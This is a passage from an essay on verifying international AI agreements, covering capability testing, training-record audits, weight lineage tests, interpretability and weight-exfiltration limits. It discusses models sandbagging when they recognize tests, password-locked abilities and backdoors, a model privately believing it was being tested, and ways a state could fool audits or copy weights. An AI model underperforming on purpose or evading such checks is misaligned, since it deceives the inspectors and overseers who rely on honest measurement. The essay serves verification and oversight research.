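3. **Check the equipment.** Inspectors confirm that the tasks are solvable with the tools provided, then try the model on a few of them. NAAIMES also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because compression or a wrong setting can weaken a model without any obvious sign.
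4. **Draw out the model's best performance.** The inspecting state should lead this work, because it has the stronger incentive to find a high score. It starts with prompts and tools, then trains on correct demonstrations of each kind of task. The inspected state checks that the training stays within the agreed amount.
5. **Score the model once on unseen tasks.** Trying several versions on the final tasks and reporting the best result would overstate the model's ability.

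Inspectors should retest with new tasks when the model changes enough or when elicitation improves. A model that scored 42% with last year's methods might exceed 50% with this year's, even though its weights are the same. The agreement should therefore require the state to keep old weights available for retesting.

**Surprise tests** give the state less time to prepare a special version of the model or tamper with the equipment. They don't help against a model that already underperforms whenever it recognizes a test. For such a model, inspectors would do better to vary what the test looks like, and anonymous tests through the state's ordinary service would also help. If the public can't use the model, inspectors would need the state's permission to mix test tasks in with real requests, but the state wouldn't need to know which requests were tests.

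A multiple-choice score well below chance suggests that the model could identify some of the correct answers and avoided them. Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right. On a 200-question test, it would get 37 or fewer right only about 2% of the time.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried to detect sandbagging by looking for scores below chance, a method taken from psychological tests for people who may be faking an impairment. The method didn't catch the small models in the experiment, which favored certain answer positions when told to underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes looking for that pattern instead, but acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. A score well below chance is therefore strong evidence of sandbagging, but a score at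 or above chance doesn't rule it out.

Inspectors should also be suspicious if a model improves dramatically after one demonstration, fails easy tasks while solving hard ones of the same kind, or repeatedly runs into broken tools. Each of these can have an innocent cause, so inspectors should test again rather than make an accusation. A gap between how well a model does at work and how poorly it does on the test is harder to explain. If a state's own engineers give a model jobs that take people a week, but it can't finish tasks for the inspectors that take people five hours, the low score is almost certainly wrong.

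A state might let inspectors question a model but refuse to let them train a copy. It could have an honest reason, such as fear of losing the weights. But training is the only method that raised both Cedar and Oak to their full ability, so without it, inspectors should treat a low score as very weak evidence of low ability.

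## Auditing training records

A capability test shows only what inspectors managed to get out of a finished model, while a training record is evidence of how the developer made it. From a genuine record, an auditor could work out how much compute went into the model, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and whether the data included examples of cyberattacks. Harack and colleagues point out that the code and data might also contain the password that unlocks abilities the developer had hidden from testers.

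A training record also contains the training methods, so it is the obvious place to look for algorithmic progress. For the same reason, a state would probably be very reluctant to let a rival read it.

### How an audit works

Shavit calls the record a *training transcript*. It contains the settings (the model's design, the rules for adjusting its weights, and the seed that fixes every random choice), the data in the order the model trained on them, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. A checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 10,000 checkpoints would take up about 8,100 terabytes.

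An audit could go like this:

1. Before training, the developer files fingerprints of its code, settings and data.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints and files a fingerprint of each one.
3. The auditor picks *segments* at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints.
4. The developer brings the code, data and checkpoints for those segments to a site that both sides trust, where the auditor confirms that they match the fingerprints.
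5. Computers at the site start from the first checkpoint, repeat the segment and compare the result with the second checkpoint.

Repeating the whole run would be more thorough, but the auditor would need as much compute as the developer.

Auditors also need to check the starting weights. Otherwise a state could train a strong model in secret, declare its weights to be a random starting point, and hand over an accurate record of the small amount of training that followed. Shavit proposes requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public formula. Finding a seed that produced a trained model would be practically impossible.

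These checks cover only the runs that a state declares. To find undeclared runs, Shavit relies on chips that occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips and ask for a training record that leads to each fingerprint. A state that hid a run would have fingerprints it couldn't explain.

Suppose a state with 100,000 H100s spends a year pushing a hidden training run about 10^25 FLOP past the agreed limit. By Shavit's formula, inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. As training methods improve, inspectors would have to check more chips, because a dangerous run would use fewer of them. If the compute required fell tenfold in a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, they would need to inspect about 7,700 chips a year for the same chance.

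### How many segments to check

Auditors can check training records at random, as they can a state's ordinary work. If a fraction *f* of the segments are false, re-running *n* randomly chosen segments catches at least one false one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance when 1% are false. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, but longer segments take more computation to repeat. If a developer divides a run of 10^25 FLOP into 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3×10^23 FLOP, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Saving checkpoints ten times as often would cut this to less than a day, but the developer would have to store ten times as many.

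The formula holds only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes only half of the false segments checked, the chance of detection in this example falls to 78%.

A more serious problem is that a cheat may need to falsify only one segment, rather than 1% of them. It could use that segment to train on undeclared data, for instance to hide a dangerous ability behind a password. Every later segment would then replay correctly, because the auditor would start each replay from a checkpoint that already contained the change. With one false segment in 10,000, the auditor's 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

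### Experiments on small models

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a check that takes less computation and that an auditor can apply to every segment. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also used published checkpoints from three open research models, the Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights.

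Their check uses the fact that a model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and less well as training continues. The auditor takes a small sample of the text that the developer claims to have used in a segment, and measures

M = (average loss on text the model never saw) − (loss on the sampled text)

at several checkpoints. Loss is the measure of prediction error, so a high M means that the model has partly memorized the sample. In a genuine record, M is highest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment. If the developer made up the checkpoint, the peak is missing. When the auditor samples 1% of the data, these tests cost about 1.3% as much as the original training. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is less than half the cost of the 300 re-runs above.

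Several published attacks broke proof-of-learning, the early scheme this work builds on, by forging convincing records. In some, the forger invents training data that moves the weights from one chosen checkpoint to the next. Choi and colleagues block this by deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data scrambles the order, so the forger can't tailor each batch to the weights at that point in the run.

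The researchers also simulated several kinds of cheating. Their tests detected a record made by joining two different training runs, and another in which they had filled a gap with blends of real checkpoints. The tests could also distinguish honest segments from segments where training had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

Secretly adding data is harder to detect, because the auditor can't measure memorization of text it doesn't have. Adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more from a collection of computer code, moved the weights noticeably further than normal. The auditor could then re-run the suspicious segment. But a modest addition to a few segments would go unnoticed. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't yet detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior, which a developer could use to make a model sandbag.

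The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data in that stage and the developer can't commit to the data in advance. This gap was tolerable in 2023, but it is large now that so much of the gain in capability comes after pretraining.

The auditor also has to see the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues leave that problem to future work, but suggest that a developer could hand over only fingerprints and bring the full files to a secure site.

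### Why chips don't reproduce results exactly

Even an honest record may fail to replay exactly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if −65,504 and 1 are added first, their sum rounds to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

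AI chips split long sums among thousands of units working in parallel, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. Badash and colleagues found a short calculation that came to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Over a long training run, these differences build up, so two honest attempts produce different weights. An auditor therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, which a cheat could exploit.

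The simplest remedy is to equip the checking site with the same model of chip the developer uses. Most machine-learning software has a mode that gives identical results every time on the same machine. If the two states train on different makes of chip, the site would need both.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get the same training results on different types of chip. The developer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in close cases. The auditor then copies those choices. This produced exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

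Exact replay makes disputes much easier to settle. If the auditor repeats a whole run and gets a different final model, the two sides can compare fingerprints at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With a million checkpoints, about 20 comparisons will find the segment where the two versions first differ.

The largest demonstration so far is a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that the training software fixes the order of every sum and every batch of data. Anyone can replay any of the roughly 81,000 training steps on ordinary hardware, including an Apple computer, and should get the same result down to the last bit. Replaying a step would reveal even one undeclared example in it. However, training cost about five times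 as much as it would with well-optimized standard software. A developer might accept that for a small public model, but is unlikely to for one that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Hawkeye* avoids this overhead because it doesn't change the original training run. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips order and round their sums, then wrote a program that reproduces this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' exactly in 100,000 random matrix multiplications, the operation that takes up most of training. The researchers haven't yet extended it to complete models or to training spread across many chips.

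Auditors could instead settle for a statistical judgment. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes that the developer post its data, design and procedure before training. The auditor then replays short segments, in which results from different chips have little time to diverge, and judges whether the run as a whole plausibly came from the declared procedure. This test will sometimes reject an honest run or accept a false one, and between rival states a false accusation could be as damaging as a missed violation.

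### Proofs that hide the record

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a record is genuine without revealing it, but such proofs have been expensive. One estimate was that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), think they can bring this down to a few percent. Their design proves only parts of the run. The developer first files fingerprints of its data, starting weights and a secret description of one training step. As the model trains, the chips publish fingerprints of intermediate results, and devices on the network cables independently record what passes between servers. The auditor then picks particular steps to check, and the developer repeats them and proves that a random sample of the numbers in them is correct.

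The sampling formula applies here too: if an error affects 1% of the numbers, checking 4,605 of them leaves only about a 10^-20 chance of missing it. The developer could also prove, step by step, that its total compute is still below an agreed limit, without revealing the model's design. This would be considerably better than trusting the compute figure in a registry entry.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of the increase comes from making the chips give repeatable results. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

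These are estimates for a system that nobody has built, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is that no one has yet produced this type of proof for the full calculation that updates a language model's weights, even for a model with only a million weights. If this can't be done, the scheme would have to be redesigned. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their weights for each word, a type many leading developers now build.

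Hardware faults are another problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that a run of this size would suffer roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without warning. Each error, taken alone, looks just like tampering. An agreement would need to set a limit on unexplained mismatches that allows for the errors of an honest state, and a careful cheat would try to stay below that limit.

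Other researchers get faster results by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an approved dataset without revealing the data or proving every step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is in effect a private capability test. The developer commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses test passages, then proves how the model performs on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds for the operations the paper covered. Because the proof covers only the finished model, proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but the proof also reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model.

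| Approach | Largest model tested | Cost | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization checks (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | Checking takes 1.3% of training compute | Data, code and weights |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | Training takes 1.2–1.4× as long | Data, code and weights |
| Fixed order of operations (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion weights | Training costs about 5× as much | Everything, because the record is public |
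| Zero-knowledge proof (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | None | Estimated 2–10% added to training | Fingerprints and proofs |

For the next few years, the practical choice is probably to replay segments of the training run at a jointly trusted site. The developer would have to bring its code there, so the audit depends on keeping that code from leaking.

### Can records reveal algorithmic progress?

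Auditors can make a crude estimate of how much a state's training methods have improved without reading any code. If the state needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some capability last year and 2×10^24 FLOP this year, its methods have become five times more efficient. Auditors need only a verified compute total and an accurate test score for each model. But they can make the estimate only after the state has used the new method in a large run, and a sandbagging model would make the gain look smaller than it was.

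Harack and colleagues suggest testing the secret methods on small models. In such a test, the state might bring its training code to a trusted site and train several small models of increasing size on data that both sides know. The site would train a matching set with public code. Plotting loss against compute for each set would show how much less compute the secret code needs to reach the same loss, and extending the curves would forecast the result of a full-sized run.

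The forecast could also expose sandbagging. If the secret code is ten times more efficient, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP should perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP using public methods. A much lower score would need an explanation.

This works only if the state uses the same code in the small test as in its large runs. If the code in the small test has the same fingerprint as the code that reproduces real segments in a replay, the state can't easily submit an older method.

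Extending the curves is less reliable. Suppose tests show that the secret code doubles efficiency at 10^19 FLOP and triples it at 10^21. If the gain keeps growing at that rate, it will be about 6.8× at 10^25. But if the true gain at 10^21 is 2.5× or 3.5×, the same calculation gives 3.9× or 10.7×. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most past progress to changes that help more in larger runs, so a small test would tend to miss the improvements that inspectors most need to know about.

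A test on known data also misses improvements in the data. By Patel and Han's figures, a test on fixed data would have shown only 3.7× of a combined gain of about 44× between 2019 and 2025. The inspected state could run a second test with its own data, but a good dataset is a trade secret too. Tests on small models also show little about reinforcement learning on long tasks, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

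Such a test would therefore give a useful lower estimate of progress in pretraining, and perhaps a reason to reduce the compute threshold. It wouldn't be enough to show that a state's methods had not improved.

### Why each test gives something away

Harack and colleagues think the training code may be the most sensitive part of a record, because it contains so many of a developer's discoveries. It's also unusually easy to steal. An inspector may be able to remember the idea behind a better training method, whereas stealing a large model's weights requires moving about a terabyte of data. Unlike stolen weights, which give a rival one model, a stolen method improves every model the rival trains afterward.

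A leak could also damage the agreement, because more efficient training methods make small hidden clusters more dangerous. Both governments therefore have some reason to keep new methods from spreading, even if neither cares about the other's commercial secrets.

The inspecting state can learn from the efficiency figure alone how far ahead its rival is, and that a large improvement is possible. Results on several datasets would show where the improvement helps, such as on computer code but not on ordinary text, which is a clue to what the method does. Inspectors might also want to run a program that checks the rival's code for a particular technique. Each check gives only a yes or no, but 20 such answers can distinguish about a million combinations of techniques.

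The inspected state could refuse any check that would reveal too much. It would want to read the checking program before deciding, but allowing that creates the same problem as letting it read secret test questions. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth, proposing different ways to show compliance, and say it's unclear where this would end. The inspecting state would also learn something from repeated refusals.

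Several partial remedies are possible. A state could write its code in standard modules, so that automated tools could check each part's behavior without a person reading all of it. Outsiders could keep public methods close to the secret ones, which would reduce hidden progress but also help everyone train stronger models. Harack and colleagues also suggest offering public access to a small model trained with the secret method. They concede that this may be unworkable for sensitive systems, since even a small model could reveal the large one's purpose. A state could also file a fingerprint of its code in a registry and publish the code later, which would at least make a false declaration riskier.

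I think the most promising version is narrow. The two states would approve one test in advance, run it on a fixed schedule, and release only the efficiency figure, rounded to the nearest factor of two. This would reveal less than running a new test whenever someone became suspicious.

### How much AI research to make public

Two governments could also stop trying to protect every method. In July 2026, researchers planning for a slowdown agreement between the United States and China compared four options and made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

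| Option | What leaves the research data centers | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, documents and experimental results | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both sides, weights for public services, and staff going home | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights for public services only | About 14% |
| Halt | Nothing new, because large-scale AI research stops | Not applicable |

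Under *total research transparency*, almost all research at leading developers would become public immediately. The weights and some of the data would stay inside the data centers, where outsiders could buy computing time to run experiments on the latest models. To prevent theft of the weights, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and require everything that leaves to be published.

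The speed limit is weaker than it sounds, because a terabyte would get through in under 12 days. The public copy is probably the more important protection, because a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research in traffic that anyone could examine.

Under *filtered transparency*, researchers and auditors from both countries would work inside a secure area. The auditors would see enough to check compliance and write reports for the outside world. Information would leak mainly through people remembering what they had learned when they went home.

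*Algorithmic security* closes that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site, with no way to send information out. But governments then have to trust a small group of auditors whose evidence they can't examine. A *halt* would avoid this problem by banning AI research that needs a lot of compute. Inspectors could enforce it with declarations and site visits, much as MIRI proposes, without reading anyone's code.

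The planners say that they aren't security experts, so the percentages are little more than a ranking. Still, the differences could matter. If methods improve tenfold in a year and a secret project elsewhere gets the leaked share of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, a 67% leak would make the project 10^0.67, or 4.7, times as efficient. A 47% leak would make it 3 times as efficient, and a 14% leak about 1.4 times. After two years, the project would be 22 times as efficient under total transparency and 1.9 times as efficient under algorithmic security.

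The planners nevertheless prefer total transparency, because they worry more about bad government decisions than about secret projects. Officials will have to judge whether a new method is safe enough to allow. If the methods are secret, the best-informed advisers will work for the companies that want permission. Public research would let academics and competitors check the same evidence, and many more people could work on making the models safe.

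Openness could also reduce the incentive to race. A company has less reason to pursue a risky new method if its competitors will have it the same day. Cheating would be harder too, since a state would have to hide a forbidden run from everyone who might examine the logs, not just a small team of overworked auditors. And a developer that secretly trained a model to favor its own interests would leave public evidence of it.

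Auditing training records would also help an agreement based on compute. Both governments could see how much capability current methods get from a given amount of training, and use that shared evidence to revise the threshold.

Publication would give the newest methods to secret projects run by any state or company with chips that inspectors hadn't found, and nobody could take the methods back. The planners respond that the agreement would also limit how fast researchers develop new methods, so there would be less to leak. But if that limit failed, total transparency would spread the new methods everywhere.

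If developers had to publish every result, they might also avoid research that could embarrass them, such as looking for bad behavior in their own models. The leading companies would lose much of their advantage, and the planners expect them and large parts of the US government to object.

I think the argument for public scrutiny is stronger while a dangerous training run still needs a cluster too large to hide. Once a few hundred chips are enough, the harm from a leaked method could exceed what good oversight of the declared projects could prevent. Publication can't be undone, so states that are unsure could start with filtered transparency and release older methods first.

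## Inspecting model weights

Inspectors who have a model's weights can measure the model, run it, train it further and observe its internal computations. They could also steal it, which makes this the most intrusive of the four checks.

Size and architecture are the easiest things to learn from a model's weights. A weights file lists every matrix of numbers and its dimensions, so an inspector can count the weights and layers in minutes and compare them with the model's registry entry. The count is a poor guide to capability. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion takes ten times the compute but doesn't change the model's size. A small model can also be padded to look larger, as one decoy was in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

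### Testing whether one model descends from another

Inspectors who find an unfamiliar model will want to know whether it comes from one they have already tested. They can't use a fingerprint for this, because it changes if the developer alters a single weight. They can instead use lineage tests, which compare the weights themselves.

These tests work because training starts from random numbers and leaves traces of them. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, which each compute one intermediate value, and their order is arbitrary. The 17th unit in a fine-tuned copy of a model usually still matches the 17th unit in the original, but there is no reason for it to resemble the 17th unit in a model that started from different random numbers.

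*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical test on this idea. The test finds the best overall pairing between the units of two models, then measures how closely the pairing follows their original order. If the models are independent, the pairing follows that order no more closely than a random shuffle would, so researchers can calculate the exact probability of such a close match arising by chance, which is the p-value.

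The researchers applied the test to 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, started as a copy of Llama 2 and was then trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. A state would therefore struggle to erase the evidence of a model's origin just by training it for longer.

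Even though the test found all 69 pairs, its true miss rate could still be about 4%. Inspectors can choose the false-alarm rate by setting the p-value cutoff. If they compare an unfamiliar model with 165 registered ones and accept any p-value below 1%, they should expect one or two false matches. With a cutoff of one in a million, the chance of even one false match is about 1 in 6,000. The stricter cutoff should miss almost no additional real relatives, because their p-values are far below it.

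However, a cheat can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to handle shuffling. In many language models, each unit computes two values and multiplies them, so a cheat has to move both values together. The second test pairs the units twice, once using each set of values, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

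This version doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It still detected a related model after the researchers replaced one of that model's layers with a wider one trained from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

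*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes another test that shuffling doesn't affect. It correctly separated three relatives of Llama 2 from seven unrelated models. But the test sets its cutoff by comparing a model with others known to be independent, and with *n* of those it can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1). Seven models would give 12.5%. To guarantee 1%, inspectors would need 99 independently trained models with the same number of layers and the same width, and nobody will train that many at the size of a leading model. The test also doesn't show which of two related models came first, so inspectors would need the registry's version log for that.

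A cruder method would be easier for a state to accept because it reveals so little about the model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reduce a whole model to eight numbers. In 29 comparisons, with similarity scored from 0 to 1, ordinary relatives scored at least 0.97 and unrelated models at most 0.23. Compressed, pruned or distilled relatives scored at least 0.91. Only the eight numbers would have to leave the building, though both states would need to watch the calculation.

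Inspectors may also suspect that two models came from the same laboratory even though they share no weights. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied over 110 pairs of models and found that earlier methods often confused unrelated models with models from the same series. Models in a series are trained by one developer in a similar way at different sizes. Their method separated the two groups much better. It could give inspectors a reason to ask whether a state has a larger, undeclared model in the same series as its declared one.

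Inspectors should use several of these tests, since each can miss some cases. *SELF* (2025) detected heavily fine-tuned relatives that an earlier weight-based method missed. *AttnDiff* (2026) found that older weight-based methods failed when large parts of a model were removed, but its own method, which compares internal activity, still worked.

Testing lineage from a model's answers alone is less accurate. With 3,000 prompts per model, the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) found 80–90% of related pairs, and 5–10% of the matches it reported were wrong.

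The main gap in weight inspection is distillation. A distilled model trained from random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights, and Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent. A state could use distillation to hide where a model's abilities came from, but it would have to pay for another training run.

### Estimating quality without asking a question

In 2021, Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney reported that they could predict trends in the quality of neural networks from the weights alone, without training or test data. This would be very useful to an inspector, because a model can't sandbag a test that doesn't involve running it.

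The method looks at each matrix of weights, W, and calculates the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different patterns in its input. In a well-trained network, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, and the large ones roughly follow a power law:

p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

The exponent α describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. Researchers use it as a sign of how well each layer has been trained.

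Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to as many as 499 language models in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*. They calculated α for each type of matrix in every layer of a model and looked for known models with a similar pattern. They then predicted the model's benchmark score by averaging the scores of those similar models, weighted by similarity.

Because an average can't be higher than the best score that goes into it, this method will underestimate a state's model if it is the most capable in the world. Inspectors most need an accurate estimate in that case.

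Post-training is another problem because Zhang and colleagues found that it barely changes the pattern. In the example they show, Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a version of it with further training, both had an α of about 2.85. That stability helps inspectors recognize a model's family, but because of it, the method would probably give nearly the same score to two versions of a model when only one had learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

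The estimate is therefore much too crude to enforce a cap, but it could still help inspectors choose which models to examine more closely. If a model scores 42% on a test and its closest relatives all score around 60%, inspectors should investigate the difference.

### Looking for hidden abilities

An inspector who can only send a model text and read its replies has to judge the model by those replies, which may understate what it can do. An inspector with the weights can also fine-tune a copy of the model, which is the best method so far for undoing sandbagging, and record the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer computes as the model runs.

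Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that inspecting activations becomes more urgent as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

Ideally, inspectors would understand a model's mechanisms well enough to certify that it lacks a dangerous ability. Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, is nowhere near this. Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent years trying to explain models completely but found this difficult, and now favors research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

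Translating activations into text has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured something about the original.

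Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

An inspector would have to be careful with these descriptions. Training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the activation, whether or not it is true. The tool also shows only what is active while the model processes a given prompt, so it may miss an ability that appears only after a secret password. And a state that knew about the tool could try to train its model to produce innocent-looking activations.

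Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Their output would be even weaker as evidence against a rival state, which could dispute what a machine-written description meant. Inspectors would do better to treat a suspicious description as a lead. If it suggested that the model was holding back on chemistry questions, they could fine-tune a copy on chemistry and see whether its score jumped.

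Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron and so can't be read neuron by neuron. Cammarata attributes that evidence to ordinary design flaws in an old image model. With improvements that developers have since adopted for other reasons, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

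Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of weights. If this is true, inspectors could study a network directly instead of training other models to interpret it. They would still have to worry about the neurons they didn't understand, since a developer with something to hide would try to put it there.

### How long it takes to copy a model

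A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. The time needed to send it out of a building is

time = (number of weights × bytes per weight) / (bytes sent per second)

A thief might not need an exact copy. Compressing each weight to half a byte usually reduces performance somewhat but cuts the copying time to a quarter.

| Outgoing data rate | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
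|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes per second | 3.3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 58 days |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 63 years | 16 years |

On a fast data-center connection, a thief would finish copying the model before anyone could react. A rate limit prevents this by sending all outgoing data through a device that restricts how much can leave per second. The device should be separate from the computers it guards, so that it still works if a thief controls all of them. It can also be simple enough for both states to take apart and check, unlike an AI chip.

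Tight limits on outgoing data are hard to combine with a public service. If 100,000 users each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the building must send 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief who could hide the weights in the replies would have a full copy in 28 hours.

An inspection site needs to send out far less data than the model contains. If inspectors took home the full transcripts of 200 tasks, at one megabyte each, the total would be 200 megabytes, or one ten-thousandth of the model's size. The agreement could cap the total data sent out per inspection as well as the transfer speed, so that a thief could not get more out by taking longer.

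Scher and Thiergart discuss another use for such limits in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A group of chips with a slow outside connection can still answer questions in text, but can't exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a training run spread over several sites. They think such a limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Keeping the weights inside one building would also make it easier to monitor every use of the model, as long as nobody had copied them before the limit took effect.

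A rate limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, which can easily hold two terabytes. Guards would have to search everyone who leaves, and any equipment that has held the weights should stay inside until both sides have watched it being destroyed.

### The owner's building or a neutral site

Inspections on the owner's premises could start soonest, and the weights wouldn't have to leave the site. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical access can often make up for technical checks that aren't ready. But if the owner controls the machines, it can load a different model or record the inspectors' questions and methods. The inspectors may also see much more of the building than the agreement requires.

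To reduce these risks, the inspectors could bring two identical machines. The owner picks one at random to take apart and search for hidden transmitters. Both sides guard the second machine until the test, and the owner destroys it afterward so that nothing that has held the weights leaves the building. This would work well for counting layers or testing lineage, which need little computing and produce only a few numbers.

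Fine-tuning a very large model takes much more equipment. Just holding a one-trillion-weight model in memory takes 11 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which for this model takes at least 88 chips, though methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer. Inspectors can't bring that much hardware to every visit, so a permanent neutral site makes more sense for this work.

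A jointly guarded site would also prevent either state from secretly changing the test, but the model's owner would have to send its most valuable model to a building it doesn't control. The host country might want a copy, and a site that held models from both rivals would be a target for every capable intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" even for re-running samples of ordinary work. A state would take a bigger risk by letting its rival's inspectors spend weeks there training and probing its best model.

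## Estimating a rival's capabilities without its consent

All four checks need the inspected state's cooperation. But if a developer publishes its model's weights, as leading Chinese companies do, a rival can test the model without asking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published the results of a series of such tests.

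### American tests of Chinese models

| Published | Chinese model | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | The best US model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
| November 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | General evaluation | The most capable Chinese model so far, but behind the leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months behind |
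| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, plus safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months behind (four months in hacking) |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Hacking only | Well below the leading US models, but above GLM-5.2 |

To estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students and test tasks like exam questions. It gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen to fit the results as well as possible. On CAISI's scale, the chance that a model solves a task is

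p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If GPT-5.5 had a 75% chance of solving a task, V4 Pro would have about an 18% chance. The best US models had reached V4 Pro's level about eight months earlier.

CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model attacked a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

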